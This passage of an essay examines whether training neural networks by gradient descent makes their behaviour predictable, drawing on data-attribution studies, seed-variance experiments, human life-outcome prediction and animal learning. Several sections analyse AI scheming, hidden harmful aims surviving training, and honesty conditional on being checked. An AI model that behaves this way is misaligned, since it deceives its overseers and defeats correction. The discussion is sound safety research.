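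Another way to check a method is to look at the examples it selects. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence*, testing three methods on grammar and factual knowledge in GPT-2-type models retrained on controlled splits of the data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question, so someone who used these scores to decide what to delete could easily delete the wrong examples.

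### Datamodels

If retraining gives the right answer, why not fit a formula to the results of retraining? A datamodel does this. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record the output of each on x', and fit

predicted output on x' = constant + sum of the scores of all the examples in the subset

An example's score describes its average effect across many training runs. The method needs no gradients, but it requires many runs. Fitting a separate score for each of a million documents would take too many full training runs of a large language model to be feasible, so researchers may score groups of data instead.

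The sum also assumes that examples don't interact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tested this assumption. Linear datamodels, which make this assumption, scored 0.34 on one task and 0.03 on another. On a task with twelve groups of training data, a datamodel that allowed for interactions reached a correlation of 0.16 with retraining, compared with 0.03 for the sum of its individual scores alone. The predictions were still weak, and the twelve-group results come from only two random seeds.

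### Following a whole training run

A third approach keeps a record of training and works out how the effect of an example spread through the later steps. The simplest version, TracIn, applies the one-step formula at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results, weighted by the learning rate at each (*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) gives the definition). It ignores what later training does to the change. A more complete formula, which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, use as their starting point, is

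effect of omitting z at step t ≈ rate · (final gradient of the test loss) · (carry-over from later steps) · (gradient of the loss on z at step t)

Each later step multiplies a disturbance to the weights by 1 − learning rate · Hessian. Near the end of training, the two-weight network that started at 0.2 and 2 has a curvature of about 4.44 in the direction that changes its output. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a disturbance in that direction by 0.56, so only about 5% remains after five steps. In the direction that leaves the output unchanged, the curvature is zero and the disturbance persists. In a larger network, the curvature can also be negative in some directions, and a disturbance grows in those directions.

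Deng and colleagues looked for the sources of error in such calculations. The largest avoidable error arose because existing methods assumed plain stochastic gradient descent, while developers usually train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's step and carries over momentum from earlier steps. Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84. The remaining error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. The test was narrower than usual because it removed an example from only one training step.

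Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, calculates exactly how an infinitely small change in the weight given to a training example would affect the final loss on a test example. It works backward from that loss through the saved steps of training, as backpropagation works backward through the layers of a network. One backward pass gives a score for every training example, but it takes three to five times as much computation as training, and each further test example requires another pass.

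The method also requires training to be "smooth", meaning that a small change in the data must not abruptly change the gradients. Ordinary training often fails this condition. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) found modified versions of training that satisfy it for models with up to two billion weights. A simpler solution is to start the calculation after a few hundred steps, but this leaves out the effects of earlier examples.

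Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for many test examples. A backward pass can start from a mixture of several losses as easily as from one, so passes from a few well-chosen mixtures can replace hundreds of separate ones. This makes the results much less accurate, as the table shows.

| Source | Language model | What the researchers removed | Correlation with retraining | Work required |
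|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights, fine-tuned | One example from one step | 0.28 to 0.67, depending on the learning rate | Grows in proportion to the number of steps |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | A random 1% of the data | 0.97 | One backward pass per test example |
| Chen and colleagues, exact | 92 million weights, fine-tuned | A random 1% | 0.995 | 500 passes for 500 test examples |
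| Chen and colleagues, mixtures | The same | A random 1% | 0.39 or 0.55 | 50 or 100 passes for 500 test examples |
| Lee and colleagues, whole run | 86 million weights, trained from scratch | Random blocks of text | 0.17 and 0.22 | One pass through 30,518 steps |
| Lee and colleagues, short windows | 152 million weights, trained from scratch | Random blocks of text | 0.86 to 0.99 | One pass through 100 steps |

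The best figures all come from fine-tuning or from short stretches of training. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a complete training run from random weights, in which small models learned arithmetic alongside web text. The carried-over quantity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even 0.4% growth multiplies a number by about 10^53 over the whole run, and standard 32-bit numbers only go up to about 10^38. Almost 45% of the scores were not finite numbers. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite, but they correlated with the results of retraining barely better than chance. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 12 retrained models for each of two seeds.

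MAGIC worked well over windows of 100 steps. On the same retraining tests, a dot product of gradients at one checkpoint had almost no correlation with the results. This method applies the formula for one step to all 100, and its failure shows how quickly changes in the gradients matter. With the smaller model, MAGIC's correlation also fell to −0.08 when a window was extended to 400 steps, though those runs also used smaller batches.

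Predictions that are accurate for one training run also do not hold for the next. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the starting weights and the order of the data, so their score of 0.97 measures how well they predict changes to one particular model. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers. Rankings from different runs were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Whether a block helps or harms seems to depend on the state of the network when it trains on that block.

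### Explaining a run and forecasting one

Most of these methods need the trained model or a record of its training, so they are better suited to finding the source of behaviour that someone has already noticed, such as emergent misalignment, than to forecasting it. MAGIC does make predictions, but about a run that differs slightly from one that has already happened. Predicting how a model will behave before training it amounts to predicting the effect of a 100% change, and MAGIC becomes less accurate as more of the data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' image classifier, its accuracy dropped from 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data to 0.78 when they removed 5%.

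In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the same kinds of text had unusually large effects in every run, but the same individual blocks did not. The researchers also removed whole categories of text partway through training. When they removed worked arithmetic examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems. It solved 126 when they removed simple facts such as "88 × 2 = 176", and 148 when they removed random text. A developer could have guessed part of this in advance, since the worked examples had the same format as the test.

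The attribution scores alone would not have given this result. Worked examples and simple facts were each two to three times as common among both the most harmful and the most helpful blocks as in the data overall. These blocks therefore had strong effects, but only deleting the whole category showed whether the model needed it. Earlier training also mattered. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic, a model first trained on computer code solved 130 problems, while one first trained on web text solved 26. A calculation that covers only the arithmetic phase cannot detect this difference, because it takes the starting weights as given.

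Small models might help predict how training data affect large ones. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites a 2025 finding by Khaddaj and others that training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. It also cites a 2023 finding by Grosse and others that the most influential texts for larger models shared fewer words with the question than those for smaller models. A small model could therefore give a fair idea of which sources matter to a large model but a poor idea of which particular documents do.

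Deng and colleagues used their formula during training to choose which examples to train on next. Forecasting an example's effect over a few steps often worked as well as calculating its influence over the whole run, or better, because errors had less time to build up.

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) come closest to forecasting a complete fine-tuning run. Fine-tuning doesn't automatically keep the kernel constant, but they proved that a penalty on the distance from the original weights can hold training close to the lazy regime. The penalty has to be moderate, because too strong a penalty prevents the model from learning the new task. Before fine-tuning began, they computed the kernel from the data and the starting weights, and used it to predict how well the model would perform depending on which layers were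 trained. They predicted only overall performance on the new task, not how the model's behaviour might change on inputs far from it.

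## Does direct adjustment of weights make behaviour predictable?

People who make the predictability claim rarely rely on calculations about single training examples. Their argument, in short, is:

1. Training changes the very connections that produce a network's behaviour.
2. The developer chooses the data and the loss.
3. The network's behaviour will therefore follow the data, in a way that no animal's behaviour could follow what natural selection rewarded.

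In a 2023 online discussion, one participant wrote that whoever controls the training data can use stochastic gradient descent to "directly mold the circuits" in a model's brain. Another called this "much too strong" and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the model on that network's scores, so they don't set the training signal themselves.

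Another problem is that the premises describe only what training does with the inputs in the data, while the conclusion covers all other inputs as well. The conclusion follows only if the data allow only one behaviour on those other inputs, or if gradient descent reliably picks the same one out of many.

### One training example and two starting points

A model with two weights is enough to show the gap:

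output = a · (first input) + b · (second input)

Suppose a developer trains the model only on the input (1, 1), with a target of 1. If both weights start at 0, the output is 0 and the two slopes are equal, so gradient descent raises both weights to 0.5. If the weights start at 1 and −1, the output is again 0 and each weight rises by 0.5, to 1.5 and −0.5. Both models then fit the training example exactly, but on the new input (1, 0), the first outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1.5.

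The two models had the same data, loss and learning rule, and every step adjusted the weights directly. The data don't settle the answer to (1, 0), but the data and the starting point do:

answer to (1, 0) = ½ · (1 + starting a − starting b)

Training never changes the difference between a and b, because the example contains no information about it. Developers usually draw starting weights at random. If each weight varied around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the answers would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07. Someone who knew only the data could then forecast the answers fairly well, but would do poorly if the starting weights were ten times as large.

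A developer can also make the starting point irrelevant by using weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it adds a penalty of 0.005 · (a² + b²) to the loss, both models eventually reach weights of about 0.498 and output that value for (1, 0). Their behaviour is now predictable, but it may not be what the developer wanted. If the models were supposed to copy the first input, the correct output was 1. Adding (1, 0) to the training data with a target of 1 would fix this from any starting point, but the developer would have to think of that case first.

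### Repeating the training of language models

Researchers can look for the same effect in real networks by repeating a training run with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. Models of the same size got similar scores on multiple-choice tests, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss suddenly jumped during training. All the models also went through the same phases of learning at about the same time.

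Even the small differences in test scores can be misleading. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes pairs of networks, trained with different seeds, whose accuracy differed by more than one percentage point. But a network's score on one half of the test barely predicted its score on the other half. The higher-scoring networks had done better on particular questions by chance and were no better in general.

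The PolyPythias models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 63%. The training data and model size were therefore a good guide to how many questions a model would get right, but a much poorer guide to which ones.

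Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that some of the same models gave to each possible next token. Early on, the models became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They grew apart when they began to use context, though all were still improving. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. At the end of training, the models were most alike on frequent words and on function words such as "the". On rare words they differed more than they had before training, when every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. This is probably because the data contain few examples of each rare word, so the starting weights have more influence.

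Chance can also affect whether a model acquires an ability at all. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tested whether the PolyPythias models could continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned to, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The ability appeared suddenly, at a different point in each run, when the model began to attend to the right earlier tokens. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, similarly found tasks on which some seeds do well, others do badly and few fall in between. As models get larger, the share of successful seeds grows smoothly. For such a task, someone who knows the data and model size can forecast the odds of success but not the result of a particular run.

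There is less evidence about larger models, because repeating their training is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives results for three seeds of a model with three billion weights. The average test score was between 54.0 and 54.5 every time. A preliminary round of training on artificial sequences raised it by 1.7 to 1.9 points. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have been misleading about whether it helped or harmed.

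### Inputs that tell two rules apart

The differences between seeds can be far larger on inputs unlike the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, their accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8%. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For example, many copies judged that if the doctor visited the lawyer, then the lawyer visited the doctor.

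*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes 100 copies of a language model that started from the same pretrained weights. They differed only in the starting weights of a final layer and in the random grouping of the training examples, yet some learned to use syntax while others treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), all the starting weights were identical and only the grouping of the training images varied. In the two set-ups that generalised best, most of the five trained models could still tell "same" from "different" on new types of image, but one or two did much worse.

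The training data can determine how often each outcome occurs. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each dataset. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer to every question in the training data, and every network scored 100% on new questions of the same kind.

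The networks also practised copying statements, and the kind of statements they copied affected which rule they learned. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, as the unicorn sentence does, all 50 networks failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them did, the networks strongly favoured the correct rule. With a mixture, some runs settled on one rule and scored either 0% or 100% on the sentences that distinguish the two, while others kept switching between the two rules.

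These results partly support the predictability claim, because with the more uniform datasets the data were enough to predict which rule a network would learn. But to make that prediction, a developer would have had to know that copying statements affects how a network forms questions. With mixed data, which are more like what developers use, the outcome depended on the seed.

The network's design matters too. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. A network could succeed by checking either that a string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets or that they were properly nested. The string "())(" passes the first check and fails the second, but the training data contained no such strings. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training,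 but they fell into groups that classified the new strings differently. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and the training settings.

Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a network had learned before testing it on the new strings. Networks whose attention focused on the places where a familiar string broke the nesting rule usually applied that rule to new strings as well. This method requires a trained network, so it can't forecast behaviour from the training data alone. A developer could still use it to learn how a network is likely to behave before anyone relies on it in unfamiliar situations.

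### Counting arguments and simplicity

Many different behaviours can fit the same training data, but gradient descent may strongly favour some of them. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose believe that it does, and that it tends to favour the behaviour developers want. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticises a common reason for expecting otherwise, known as a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* defines this as an argument that, because a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had applied this reasoning to scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so it can pursue other aims later. A schemer could have almost any aim and still earn a high reward, while a well-behaved model needs fairly specific aims, so there seem to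 be more ways to be a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks cannot generalise. They describe a network trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers to nearly all the other pairs, yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen. Similarly, in the two-weight model, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the training example, and different choices of weights can give any answer to (1, 0), but gradient descent from small starting weights always leads to an answer near 0.5.

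A network can fit its training data and still fail on other data. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do this. These networks classified the training data almost perfectly but were right less than 53% of the time on new data, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data, although many of the bad networks had weights similar to that network's.

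A common explanation is that gradient descent is more likely to reach simple functions because many different weight settings produce them. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little. They think this tendency makes scheming less likely, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it was no longer being tested.

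The addition example is a convincing answer to an argument that simply counts possibilities. It helps less in predicting what a network will do in unfamiliar situations, because the new sums were much like the training sums. The 100 copies of BERT also generalised well to new sentences of the familiar kind, but their results varied enormously when McCoy and colleagues swapped subject and object. Belrose and Pope cite evidence that networks with better scores in training do better even on fairly different test data, but the copies of BERT had almost the same score on the standard test. Belrose and Pope say it is an open question which learned patterns become more or less influential out of distribution.

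A preference for simplicity is also not enough to identify the rule a network will learn. In experiments by Li and colleagues, weight decay made networks with one or three layers more likely to count brackets, but made those with two layers more likely to learn nesting. Which rule is simplest therefore depends on the network, and a person's idea of the simplest rule may be a poor guide to what the network will learn.

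### Control without understanding

In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Pope and Belrose called AI systems "white boxes" because developers can read and change every weight. Nate Soares objected in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Pope replied that the essay's point had nothing to do with understanding, because methods that use the weights directly are better at controlling a system even if the person using them has no idea how it works inside.

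That answer is about control, which doesn't require prediction. A developer who observes bad behaviour can train against it without having predicted it. But to correct it, the developer must find an example of the behaviour, or at least have a loss that is higher when it occurs. Direct access to the weights doesn't help a developer find the cases where a network will go wrong.

Soares and Pope also disagreed about human values. Soares again objected that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. Pope replied that the essay was about which ideas a network learns first and how easily they come to guide its decisions. Pope argued that human values are easy to learn in this sense, so a system would come to act on them before it was capable enough to destroy civilisation. Experiments on bias toward simple functions don't directly test this prediction about the order of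 learning.

According to Soares, the hardest problem is testing such a theory where it matters most. Newton's mechanics passed many tests but failed at very high energies. Similarly, a theory of how AI systems learn could fit every current model but fail for the first system with a real opportunity to act against people, when a mistake might be impossible to correct.

### Would a larger memory make honesty less likely?

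Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that direct adjustment could make honesty less likely. A small genome cannot hold a complete guide to when lying helps, and our ancestors needed to seem honest before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe. Genes that made people care about honesty were a simple way to make them look honest. Gradient descent, however, can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so a model can learn to be honest in some situations and not in others, without needing one simple disposition that covers them all. They accept that gradient descent has some bias toward simple solutions, but they think natural selection has a much stronger one.

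A small genome is not enough to produce kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention that lions routinely kill the cubs of other lions. A network with room for many exceptions also won't necessarily learn them. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones, even though they could store more. Qin and colleagues found that networks trained on sentences with many different structures learned a general rule, while those trained on sentences with few structures memorised. Varied data may therefore provide some of the pressure toward general rules that a small genome provided in evolution.

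However, a model could still learn the wrong general rule, such as "be honest when someone can check", like the dog that behaves only when people are watching. Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. Researchers could at least test the argument about storage by training networks of different sizes on the same data and seeing whether the larger ones make more exceptions to a rule such as honesty.

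### Desires that nobody acts on

"AI is easy to control" also argues that training would remove a secret plan to harm people, because the circuits behind the plan would be doing nothing useful and gradient descent could turn them into circuits that improve performance. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, replies that a person can have a secret desire for years and never act on it. Millions of thoughts and constant changes to the brain's synapses in that time don't necessarily erase the desire. Direct adjustment therefore does not guarantee that unused aims disappear.

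Byrnes suspects that the brain changes desires mainly through temporal-difference learning, a much cruder tool than gradient descent. If so, secret human desires are weak evidence about current language models. Byrnes is more concerned with future systems that learn as brains do, and grants that many of the essay's optimistic claims would be plausible if powerful AI were trained like today's language models. (Byrnes finds some of the pessimistic claims about such systems plausible too.)

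Belrose replied by asking why anyone would expect the human reward system to overwrite every secret desire, and how Byrnes knows that it doesn't. A desire with no effect on behaviour may never meet a reward or punishment that would change it, but the same could happen to a circuit in a network. If the circuit doesn't affect the output for any training input, the slope of the loss is zero in the direction that changes the circuit, as it was for the difference between a and b in the two-weight model. Pope and Belrose's argument therefore requires unused circuits to have some disadvantage, such as taking up room that the network could use for something else.

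The bracket experiments contain a small example of this. Some of the one-layer networks classified new strings by their first symbol alone. They could not have been using this method on familiar strings, because it misclassifies half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the method was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. It appeared only in networks trained without weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights. In this case unused circuits survived ordinary gradient descent, and weight decay seems to have been enough to remove them. A secret plan would be much more complex than a leftover method in a tiny network, and it might be harder to remove because it could be useful to the network in other ways.

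### Systems that choose their own experience

Byrnes also questions how much a developer would control the data. A person can discover something important just by thinking about string theory, with no new information from outside. This thinking changes the brain, which affects later thoughts. Language models normally keep the same weights while they work on a problem, but a future system might update them. Its developers might then be unable to control what it learned, even if they controlled everything it saw. Any tests they ran before it learned something new would also have been on a slightly different system from the one in use.

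Belrose's answer is to test this kind of learning too, by letting the system learn for a while in different environments and observing the results. Learning during use can be unstable, but the instability would harm a system's abilities as well as its good behaviour. Pessimists therefore need a specific reason to expect it to harm behaviour more than abilities, and in ways that tests would miss. Belrose also argues that the case for control extends beyond language models to any system whose circuits developers can optimise directly, instead of relying on rewards and punishments from outside.

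Another participant pointed out that reading the morning newspaper rarely changes anyone's character, and that someone who had studied a person closely for a year would have a good idea of what kind of news could change it. Byrnes answered that years of change are a better comparison, because companies would want AI systems that can learn unfamiliar jobs as they go, as the founder of a new business does, and a person's values can shift a good deal over years of such learning.

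Belrose's tests could reveal common, fairly quick changes, but they are less suited to changes that are rare or take longer than the tests. Even current training doesn't give developers full control of the data. Reinforcement learning can reward or penalise only what a model tries, so two copies given the same tasks can learn from different data if they happen to try different things early on.

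## How predictable are people from what they have experienced?

Human brains also learn by adjusting connections directly, so people are a test of the claim that this makes learned behaviour predictable. If the claim were true, knowing what a person had experienced should be enough to predict how they would behave.

Some kinds of behaviour are very predictable from experience. A child who grows up among Japanese speakers will speak Japanese, whatever their ancestry. Most children who spend several years at school learn to read, while people who get no teaching rarely do. Someone who practises the violin every day for ten years will be able to play it. Pope's example, that a person who grew up loving dogs would not wipe them out, is a similar but less certain prediction about values.

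In most of these cases the person practised the behaviour thousands of times, with frequent correction, in situations much like the ones they later faced. The predictions are also coarse. We can predict that someone who grew up in Osaka will speak Japanese, but not what opinions they will express, and we can't tell from ten years of lessons how good a violinist will be. Similarly, when language models were trained with different seeds, their overall scores were much easier to predict than their individual answers.

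### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that researchers held in 2017 to find out how well anyone could forecast individual lives. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Study staff interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, whom they also tested and measured at home. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine.

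The entrants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance ("grit"), eviction, material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. They could see these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The organisers scored the 160 valid entries by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

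*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports forecast scores on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1 and guessing the average for everyone scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. With a score of 0.19, the typical error is only 10% smaller than with guessing the average.

The best entries did only somewhat better than a simple formula with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. A more sophisticated algorithm would therefore probably not have done much better with the same data.

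Some of these outcomes are poor tests of what anyone learned. Landlords decide on evictions and employers decide on layoffs, so even complete knowledge of a parent's brain would not have been enough to predict them. Grades and perseverance are closer to learned behaviour, but the best scores for those were only 0.19 and 0.06.

Most other outcomes for the same families were also hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reports predictions of 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median score was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The most predictable outcomes included whether the caregiver was married to the child's other biological parent (0.63) and the child's height (0.62). A model using only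 the child's sex and height at age nine matched the best height model almost exactly.

### What the predictions missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts had failed. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the best prediction. They divide the error into two parts:

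average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Suppose two children have identical records up to age nine, but their grade averages at 15 are 2 and 4. The best single prediction for both is 3, which leaves an average squared error of 1. No algorithm can reduce this error without more information about the children. An algorithm that predicted 3.5 would have an average squared error of 1.25, and the additional 0.25 is learning error.

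The interviews revealed several causes of irreducible error. Bella reported an average of 1.50 instead of the predicted 3.06. Her father had died after the period covered by the data, and her mother had become depressed. Charles reported 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 because he spent that term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother found out. In other cases, the relevant facts existed before age nine, but the study had recorded them in too little detail or not at all. Hennessey had said that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest of four possible answers but did not show how bad the relationship was.

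These explanations are plausible, and the interviews are more trustworthy because the main interviewer did not know the child's actual or predicted grades. But the families already knew how things had turned out when they gave the explanations. Other children lose a parent and keep good grades, so even a record of every death might not have produced accurate forecasts.

Learning error arose because entrants had only 2,121 families with known outcomes to learn from, too few for 12,942 variables. Even if each variable had only two values, there would be more possible combinations than atoms in the universe. Recording more about each person reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error unless the number of people also grows.

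*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used government records on all of the country's nearly six million residents aged 18 to 45. The best model using these records found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it predicted would have a child did. Training on more than about 100,000 people hardly improved the results.

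Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much chance limits prediction. They simulated conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure, and scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even a model given every relevant fact about people's plans and circumstances would score only between 0.88 and 0.96 on the government records. The best real model scored 0.59, so the simulated kinds of chance explain some of the failure, but most of it must have other causes.

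Other entrants used a survey with usable data from only 1,382 people, and their best model scored 0.76. Births were more common in this group, which made a high score easier, but the register model did no better than the survey model when the researchers tested both on the same people. Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. These intentions, which are part of a person's present state, were more useful for prediction than many facts about the past. Similarly, a trained bracket network's attention often predicted its behaviour better than its training data did.

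### What twin and adoption studies measure

Another approach is to compare people who grew up in the same home. Plomin (2022), in *Nonshared environment*, explains the two usual designs. Twin studies compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average only half of the genes that differ between people. Adoption studies compare relatives who share genes but not a home, such as birth parents and the children they gave up for adoption. The simplest calculation for twins is

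genes = 2 · (correlation of identical twins − correlation of fraternal twins)

shared upbringing = (correlation of identical twins) − genes

everything else = 1 − (correlation of identical twins)

In *Evidence of large genetic influences on dog ownership*, Fall, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to a question close to Pope's example. They matched 85,542 Swedish twins with the national dog registers. Among women, the correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.35 for fraternal twins. The formulas attribute 46% of the variation to genes, 12% to shared upbringing and 42% to everything else. A fuller model gave 50%, 6% and 44%, with a range of 0% to 18% for upbringing. The team's preferred model left out upbringing and attributed 57% of the variation to genes among women and 51% among men. Shared upbringing had a detectable effect only in early adulthood.

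People who had pets as children are more likely to have them as adults, but these results suggest that genes inherited from their parents are part of the reason. Studies of DNA give weaker support for this. In *The genetic architecture of dog ownership*, common gene variants accounted for about 12% of the variation in ownership among Swedish twins, but only about 2% after the researchers added people from other groups. Many people also value dogs without owning one and would be horrified at the idea of wiping them out, so Pope's forecast could be right even if growing up with dogs has little effect on who buys one.

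The estimated effect of shared upbringing is also small for many other traits. Plomin cites a 1976 study of 850 sets of twins in which the environment accounted for at least half of the variation in personality, but hardly any of this came from influences that made twins alike. Cognitive abilities are a partial exception. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* reports that the same study attributed about 25% of the variation in these abilities to shared upbringing. In *The Genetic and Environmental Origins of Learning Abilities and Disabilities*, the figure for early school learning was 15% to 20%, even though the twins went to the same school and often had the same teacher.

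These percentages describe only the differences between people in one population at one time. In a town where every family speaks Japanese, upbringing would explain none of the differences in native language, even though the children would speak Japanese because of their upbringing. The percentages also cannot be used to predict what a new kind of upbringing would do. Plomin describes this as the difference between "what is" and "what could be".

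"Shared" here also covers only influences that make children in the same family more alike. If the same divorce upsets one child and relieves another, those effects count as nonshared. The nonshared portion also includes friends, illnesses, chance events in brain development and measurement error. A low figure for shared upbringing therefore means that the home someone grew up in is a poor guide to how they differ from other people, but it doesn't mean that experience has little effect.

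Researchers have so far had little success predicting the differences by measuring each child's experiences separately. Plomin describes a study of 4,000 pairs of twins in which parents' ratings of their children's environment, from preschool to adolescence, predicted only 0.2% of the nonshared variation in behaviour problems at age 21. Such ratings capture very little of a childhood, but Plomin suspects that much of the remaining variation is random and arises inside the body.

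Experiments with fish support this suspicion. The Amazon molly produces genetically identical offspring that need no parental care. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, isolated these fish at birth in highly standardised tanks, and the fish still developed different habits. *Born This Way*, which tracked 107 mollies through their first 28 days, traces these differences to before birth. Small early differences could therefore have lasting effects even when genes and later experience are almost the same. Similarly, two networks with different starting weights can learn different rules from the same data.

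### Training that ran into instinct

Researchers know the relevant training of an animal in an experiment far better than anyone knows a person's childhood. In *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning*, John Garcia and Robert Koelling (1966) gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a click when they drank. They then made some of the rats ill with radiation or a toxic salt and gave others an electric shock. The flavour and the light-and-click had accompanied the punishment equally often, so a learner that only registered which events occur together would have learned to avoid both.

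When the experimenters later presented the cues separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and click, while those that had received shocks avoided the light and click but not the flavour. Gemberling and Domjan (1982) found a similar selectivity in one-day-old rats, using taste and texture as the cues. This makes an innate disposition much more likely, because rats that young have had little chance to learn from earlier meals that illness tends to follow food, as adult rats might have.

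Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, reported failures of reward training in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961). They rewarded a raccoon with food for dropping coins into a container. When it had two coins, it kept rubbing them together and dipping them in and out of the container, although this delayed the food. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", but after some weeks they began dropping the coins on the way and pushing them around with their snouts. The Brelands concluded that learned behaviour drifts toward a species' instinctive behaviour, in these cases its ways of handling food. Very similar training had different results in raccoons and pigs.

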